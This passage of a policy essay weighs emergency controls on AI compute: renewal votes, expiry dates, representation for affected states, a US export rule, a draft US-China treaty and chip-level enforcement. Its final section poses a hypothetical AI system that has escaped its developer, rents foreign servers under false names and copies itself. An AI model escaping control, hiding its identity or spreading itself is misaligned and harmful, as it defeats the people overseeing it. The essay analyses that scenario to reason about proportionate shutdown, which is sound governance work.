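| 80% | 16 | 12 of 16 | 20% |

The first three votes would rarely end control by mistake, but the 80% vote would do so one time in five. If the states held an 80% vote every two months and judged the danger afresh each time, control would have only a 26% chance of lasting a year. The escalator therefore suits a short emergency much better than long-term control, which would need a treaty before the 80% votes began.

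If the affected states voted freely, requiring a simple majority would be enough to stop abuse. Suppose the danger has passed and each state still has a 10% chance of voting to continue. The chance that seven do so is about 0.05%. Higher requirements matter when states do not vote freely. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59% while it sits on the Security Council, which suggests that votes there can be bought. A supplier state that can promise chips could probably win over seven governments, but twelve would be harder.

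A measure can last for years even if each renewal requires a demanding vote. The European Union's main economic sanctions on Russia need the agreement of every member every six months, and the members renewed them each time from 2014 to 2025. In December 2025, when some members seemed likely to block a renewal, the Union moved its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets to another legal basis that did not require unanimity. Hungary and Slovakia objected. Any escalator for AI compute would need a rule that prevents a state that fails to win renewal from imposing the same control under a different law.

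### How often governments renew expiring powers

The American record suggests that renewing emergency powers is normal. American economic emergencies are renewed yearly, so one that lasts ten years, as many do, has been renewed nine times. Nobody seems to have counted renewals across all countries and kinds of emergency power.

Legislatures also renew most powers that are important to the executive. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress set an end date for 16 surveillance powers. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020. Britain passed a temporary anti-terrorism law within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it about 25 years later.

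Other powers have ended on time. The European Union introduced its COVID-19 travel certificate in July 2021 with a one-year limit, extended it once, and let it lapse in June 2023. An American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it.

In the last two cases, many people who disliked the measure could vote in the places that had to renew it. People abroad who live under American compute controls cannot vote in American elections, so renewing those controls would probably be easier, though this is an inference from a few cases. A high rate of renewal is not always a fault, because lawmakers should renew the power if the danger continues. A better sign of trouble is that they renew it year after year without narrowing it or asking for new evidence.

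### A date for representation

The states affected by a control may never gain a say in it, even if it expires and is properly renewed. A dated route to representation is a promise that they will have votes by a set date and that the control will lapse otherwise.

In 1949 the United Nations General Assembly set such a date for a whole country, deciding that the former Italian colony of Somalia should become independent after ten years under Italian administration. An advisory council of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines assisted and observed the administration. Somalia became independent in July 1960, a few months early. South Africa, by contrast, had governed neighbouring South West Africa since 1920 under a League of Nations mandate with no end date. It stayed after the General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and the territory became independent, as Namibia, only in 1990. The cases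 also differed in that Italy, unlike South Africa, had lost the war and depended on the United Nations for its role.

States affected by emergency controls on AI compute could receive the evidence and have seats on the review body from the first day, gain votes on renewal within six months, and have a treaty within two years. The United States could begin with only the five countries that need licences under the November rule.

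The current American government is unlikely to offer this. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI".

### Making a powerful state keep its promise

All eight conditions face the same objection. If the United States promised to end its control on 1 March and then changed its mind, no affected state could stop it. The law professor Adrian Vermeule made a similar point in 2006 when he called Ackerman's plan self-defeating. His reason was roughly that a legislature too weak to resist a president in an emergency would also be too weak to enforce the escalator.

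An expiry date in domestic law is harder for a government to ignore than a promise to other countries. When an American statute lapses, officials lose their authority under it, and a chip company can export without a licence. The company has a strong financial reason to do so, and if the government prosecutes, it has to show a court which law the company broke. The expiry date therefore also benefits foreigners, who have no vote on the law. But when the Export Administration Act lapsed, presidents used emergency orders to keep its rules in force, so a new statute controlling compute would also have to forbid extending its rules that way.

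The courts' power to limit emergency control depends on the same statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies. American judges could still enforce an expiry date fairly well, because whether it has passed is a simple question, but they would have much less power to decide whether a particular license refusal was proportionate. Congress could change that by allowing court challenges to licensing decisions, including challenges by foreign buyers.

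Another possible limit is reciprocal leverage, where each side can retaliate if the other breaks its word. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to companies' subsidiaries, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. The exchange worked because each side had something the other wanted. Brazil and Indonesia have less to withhold. The US suspended its rule because of China's leverage, not because the rule was unsafe or unfair, so leverage protects strong states whether or not their objections are justified.

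The Netherlands has more leverage, because Washington needs Dutch restrictions on lithography machines. The Dutch government could renew those restrictions one year at a time, and only if the affected states had received their promised seats. South Korea could do the same with memory chips. Both countries would risk American retaliation, but they could act without a new institution.

Engineers may eventually be able to build some of the conditions into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that would sit between the chip and the outside world. This processor could check, for example, how much computing a training run had used. It could also enforce rules, and states could arrange for the rules to change only when several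 of them had signed the update. Engineers could then write an expiry date into a limit on training, so that the limit would end on that day unless enough states signed a renewal, and nobody would have to persuade the strongest state to lift it.

Petrie and his colleagues warn that a global system for controlling compute "would have significant potential for abuse". To reduce this danger, they would require several major states to approve every rule, so that no single state could use the system for its own political goals. This would not protect affected states from goals that the major states share, such as keeping the best AI for themselves. Requiring approval from some affected states as well would protect them better.

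The system would also bind countries unequally. Petrie and colleagues admit that a state able to make chips could gradually leave by producing ones without the enclosure. An affected state could not, so the rules might hold Brazil long after the United States had stopped obeying them. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that the major states would stay in if

- they could detect cheating soon enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning the race at 75% or less;
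- they thought that racing carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe; and
- they valued winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation gives similar limits. If the balance of power is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a state would be almost indifferent between cheating and staying in. States that think a catastrophe is unlikely, or that badly want to win, would leave.

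The effect of a disagreement between states is just as important. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive regular updates, for example every three months, to keep their security current. If these updates needed signatures from four of five states, any two states could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Chips that missed an update could instead return to a basic set of permissions, but then a thief could escape newer limits by blocking updates. A compromise would be to separate routine security updates from rules that restrict use, so that a disagreement ended the restrictions without stopping the chips. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, and these could include hospital software.

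None of this technology is ready to use. Petrie and colleagues expect that making the enclosures secure and the checks sophisticated enough could take several years, though Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design, test and start fitting one version to existing chips in under two years. A version that only verified claims, without enforcing rules, would give supplier states no new power to coerce anyone, so affected states could accept it with less risk. Inspectors could also use it to check the supplier states' own data centres. Even the full version would control only chips that already exist. When a limit expired, the chips in Jakarta would run freely again, but the United States could still refuse to sell Indonesia more chips.

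## Three cases of compute control put to the test

We apply the emergency arguments to a rule already in force, a draft treaty and an imagined runaway system. For each case, we ask whether there is an emergency, who declared it, which argument supports the control, and which of the eight conditions the control meets.

### What the US rule of 16 November restricts

The worldwide part of the rule covers data centres outside the United States that rent computing power to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS requires a licence once such companies can use more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chip power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 Nvidia H100 chips or 223 of the newer B300s.

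That is a small amount for training the most capable models. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Leading American developers had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a training run by 2025, and a run of that size would take these chips more than ten years. Defenders can reply that a stolen model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and that a higher limit would let a company combine several medium-sized rentals into a large cluster.

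### Whether anyone declared an emergency

BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites a think tank's remark that agencies often keep this procedure for emergencies. But BIS relied on the 2018 export-control statute, which lets it skip prior public comment without claiming an emergency.

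The rule's history makes it hard to argue that there was no time to consult. Chinese companies have been renting American chips in Southeast Asia for several years. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the previous administration's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, and it took 18 months to issue a replacement, which was more than enough time for a sixty-day consultation.

BIS could reply that buyers would have rushed to import chips if it had announced the licence requirement in advance. This is a fair reason for skipping the consultation, but it does not show that a catastrophe was near. BIS also gave data centres that already serve Chinese companies ninety days to get a licence, which is a long time to leave them running if it thought they might cause a disaster.

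### Catastrophe or rivalry

According to Johnson, the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026) reports that the US government is worried about cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation. In an earlier policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that chips for training AI could also help China and similar states with weapons of mass destruction.

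Such weapons could cause a catastrophe, so the safety and rivalry motives overlap. But none of these reasons concerns an AI system escaping its operators' control. The rule often mentions "super intelligence" but uses the term for AI in general. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a definition under which software that ranks products for online shoppers counts as an "SI tool".

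The US policy on direct sales to China is also difficult to explain as a defence against catastrophe. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and introduced case-by-case review. The H200 has the same rated performance as the H100. Exporters must show that the sales will not leave American customers short, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026).

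Suppose American customers bought 200,000 H200s. With licences, Chinese customers could buy up to half as many, or 100,000, which is about 130 times as many as a data centre in Malaysia can rent to them without a licence. If Washington thought that Chinese training runs endangered everyone, it would have no reason to tie the limit to American demand.

The two policies make more sense if the aim is to keep China behind the United States while still earning money from it. The November rule keeps case-by-case review for the less powerful chips, according to A&O Shearman. On the day BIS released the rule, President Trump said that selling chips below the most advanced level was "a good thing, not a bad thing", CBS News reports in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

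Two other features of the rule point the same way.

- It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Virginia.
- It removes an earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which BIS had announced it would not enforce.

The exemption for American data centres can reasonably be defended, because US officials can inspect them. Dropping the control on weights is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

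The best argument that the rule still serves safety is that a larger American lead would give American developers time to be careful. But the rule does not require them to use the time that way. Rivalry therefore seems to be the main motive, although the fear of AI-assisted weapons is probably sincere. A state may have good reasons to withhold military technology from a rival, but these are ordinary security reasons that hold without an emergency argument.

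### Which conditions the rule meets

| Condition | The November rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold for the danger | Measures computing power and customers' nationality, not what any model can do |
| Separate declarer | None, since the executive branch makes the rule and enforces it |
| Proportionality | Partly met, since BIS reviews licences case by case and exempts shopping and social-media recommendations |
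| Equal treatment | Partly met, since the data-centre control covers American operators abroad but the five-country licence exempts American-owned buyers |
| Review by someone able to end it | Weak, since BIS itself considers the comments and courts have little power over its decisions |
| Compensation | None |
| Expiry | None, since an interim final rule stays in force until BIS changes it |
| Route to representation | None |

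BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign of a split within the government over the rule.

WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS acted anyway. Affected states had no vote on the rule, and arguably American voters had none through Congress either.

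BIS also claims that a 2023 control already covered renting chips in data centres used mainly by Chinese companies, and it advises companies that broke it to report themselves. A data centre in Malaysia that followed the published advice might therefore find that it had been breaking American law for three years.

### How Malaysia and Brazil responded

Malaysia first asked Washington what the rule meant. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements. A week later the second finance minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB expects Malaysia to be hit hardest in Southeast Asia, but estimated that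 in the worst case, with six months of disruption, the rule would lower the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, which is a fairly small loss.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament he would let Washington require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump this in person.

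Anwar's answer looks like a negotiation, which is more than most affected states get, but he also said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip industry. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), if a government tolerates evasion, the United States could restrict imports from the country, block exports of other kinds of chips to it, or downgrade it in the export-control system. A government's agreement is weak evidence of consent when refusing to cooperate could bring such penalties.

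Malaysia was already tightening its own controls. In July it introduced requirements on the export and transit of high-performance American chips, and its trade minister had promised a disclosure law for data centres four days before BIS released its rule. Washington could have tried to build on these measures before imposing its own.

However, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Malaysia's ministry did not yet know which Chinese customers the country's data centres had. An analyst explained that nobody had previously required operators to disclose their customers, and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. A host government that does not know who uses its data centres can't promise to stop dangerous users, so the US government had some reason to want its own check.

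The main complaint in Brazil is unequal treatment. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) explains that a Brazilian cloud company must wait for the US government to decide each application, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google need only have their suppliers file monthly reports. ABES, a trade body for about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, says this could make competition unequal. Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the effect.

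The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not explaining why Brazil is on the list. It gives the most likely reason as a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. If so, BIS imposed a licence requirement on every Brazilian buyer because of one project, although it could have put conditions on that project alone.

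The exemption may also change who owns computing power in the five countries. If local companies have to wait for licences and American ones do not, more of the new chips will go to American clouds, which can already cut off a customer. Even though the chips have no built-in off switch, the US government would then have more power to shut down computing in Brazil.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

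Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has strict main terms and, unlike the November rule, addresses the danger of people losing control of a superintelligent system.

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and runs above 10<sup>22</sup> must take place under monitoring.
- Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a facility that inspectors monitor.
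- Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members normally refuse to sell chips to non-members.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to verify.

The 758 chips that BIS lets a data centre rent out without a licence could reach the draft's training limit in less than six weeks. But the draft would apply the same limit to OpenAI and to Chinese developers, whose current models far exceed it.

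The treaty's greatest advantage over the November rule is that the United States and China would give up the most dangerous work themselves, so neither could use the treaty to keep racing while others stopped. Their past contribution to the danger would also matter less, because they would be stopping that work.

States that sign freely need no emergency argument, since they have consented. Scher and colleagues expect other states to follow once the two leaders agree. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is some precedent for this. It phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with states that did not join, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. But substitutes for most of the chemicals became available fairly soon, and no state gained military power by refusing to join.

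The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons is a closer comparison. About 190 states have joined it. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. Most states will probably follow two great powers, but the few that refuse may be the ones that matter most. An AI treaty would make such states easier to restrain as long as they could not make advanced chips themselves.

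The draft relies on emergency reasoning to justify action against states that stay out. If there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, members may act against them even if they are not in the coalition. Members should normally start with measures such as sanctions, but may go on to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the danger is over.

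These are sensible limits, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not accepted it. A training run is not an armed attack, so members could not claim self-defence, and necessity does not cover the use of force. To bomb a data centre in a country that had refused to join, members would need Security Council approval or would have to admit that they were breaking the law.

The draft also does poorly on expiry because it has no end date. A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must then help inspectors ensure it cannot build dangerous AI, and the coalition may still act against it. Leaving would therefore achieve very little for a country like Brazil, while the United States or China could leave and resume training, since hardly anyone could stop them.

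The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a better rule, which required its members to meet after 25 years to decide whether to continue it. This gave the states without nuclear weapons a chance to ask whether the nuclear states had kept their promise to work towards disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons gave up much of their leverage. A treaty on AI compute could come up for renewal every five years, with the states that cannot make chips holding enough votes to end it.

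### What Trump and Xi have agreed

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement calls the latter an AI dialogue. Neither arrangement limits either country's training or chips. The November rule was issued ahead of another meeting between the two leaders (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*).

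These talks count a little against the claim that consent is impossible to obtain. If the two main rivals can agree on a channel for incidents, they might also agree on simple safety measures. But a ban on frontier training would be a far larger step, and a government that publishes new controls just before a summit may want bargaining power more than a treaty.

The affected states have no seat in these talks and could lose from an agreement. Malaysia, for example, can currently tell Washington that it will also accept Chinese investment, because China is a rival supplier. It would lose that option if the United States and China agreed to keep advanced chips away from everyone else without limiting their own companies. A deal between them would benefit other states only if it first restrained the two countries themselves.

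### A system that copies itself across rented servers

The next case is hypothetical and fits the emergency argument much better. An AI system has escaped from its developer and is renting servers in a foreign data centre under false names. Tests before the escape showed that it can help design a pathogen. The host country is in the middle of a coup, and none of its officials can be reached. The chips contain a remote switch that a supplier state can use within three hours.

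At six in the morning the system is running on 40 of the data centre's 2,000 servers, and the number doubles every six hours. It will fill the building in about 34 hours and then spread to other places, where nobody could find every copy. Since the switch takes three hours to work, the supplier state has about 31 hours to decide. If the number doubled every two hours, the state would have about eight.

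All five premises of the emergency argument are plausible here.

1. The danger is grave and urgent, because people have measured what the system can do and can watch it spread.
2. The control would work, because every copy is on chips that the supplier state can disable.
3. Nobody can get the host's consent in time.
4. The host cannot isolate the servers, so there is probably no milder way to stop the system.
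5. Others can check afterwards whether the supplier state told the truth, since the copies will still be on the disks.

A plea of necessity would probably succeed too, unless the system came from one of the supplier state's own companies.

The host has not answered, which is importantly different from refusing. A government that refuses may know something the supplier state does not, for example that the "escaped system" is a customer's ordinary software, or that its own engineers will isolate the servers by noon. The supplier state has 31 hours, so it should listen to such an objection. A host that cannot answer provides no objection to consider, and almost any government would want someone to stop the system.

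Acting early also makes the measure less intrusive. At first, the supplier state needs to disable only 40 servers, or 2% of the data centre. After a day it would have to disable 640, or 32%, and would be much more likely to disrupt a hospital's records. If it can identify the right servers, it should not wait until the last possible hour. It can ask a laboratory in another country to check the evidence while it keeps trying to reach the host, then act the same morning. Since engineers can switch the chips back on, a mistaken shutdown would be expensive but not permanent.

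The argument would weaken quickly if the details changed. If some copies were running on Huawei chips, the switch would not reach them, so using it would cause harm without removing the danger. If the system copied itself but could do nothing dangerous, shutting down part of a country's computing would be an overreaction. If the host were China, a sudden shutdown might look like the start of an attack, so the supplier state would have good reason to use the incident channel to call before shutting anything down.

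Parts of the case are already realistic even without an off switch in the chips, because the US government could order an American cloud company that owned the servers to end the service.

### What the next day does not license

By the next morning the copies have stopped running and spreading. The most urgent part of the danger has passed, so the supplier state is now permitted to do less.

| Time | What the supplier state may do |
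|---|---|
| First morning | Disable the servers that hold copies, and tell the host and other states at once |
| First day | Publish the evidence, except details that would help someone copy the system |
| Within three days | Keep the servers off while an independent panel checks the evidence, and restart them if it does not confirm the emergency |
| Up to fourteen days | Keep them off until inspectors confirm that engineers have deleted the copies |
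| Afterwards | Restore everything and pay for the losses |

Suppose a new government takes over in the host country on the second day and wants to restart everything before anyone has deleted the copies. The supplier state may keep the affected servers off, because restarting them would bring the danger back. But if the new government offers to delete the copies itself, with inspectors watching, the supplier state should accept. It has no right to insist on its own engineers just because it trusts them more.

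Officials who have just prevented a disaster will be tempted to go further. They might want to search the other customers' files while they have access, or refuse to sell the country any more chips, but neither step would reduce the danger from the system, because it has already been deleted.

On Tuesday, the emergency argument does not justify demanding that every country accept remote switches. The third premise was true on Monday morning, but it is now false because other governments can be reached and there may be months to negotiate. This demand is still the more serious temptation, since the next escaped system might be on chips without a switch.

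A defender could reply that the next escape might happen on Wednesday. The supplier state can act if there is evidence of another escape, but if the mere possibility were enough, one successful shutdown would justify permanent control over everyone.

Repeated escapes would weaken the supplier state's position in one respect. If it had still not offered other countries a say in when to use the switch by the fifth escape, it could not blame a lack of time.
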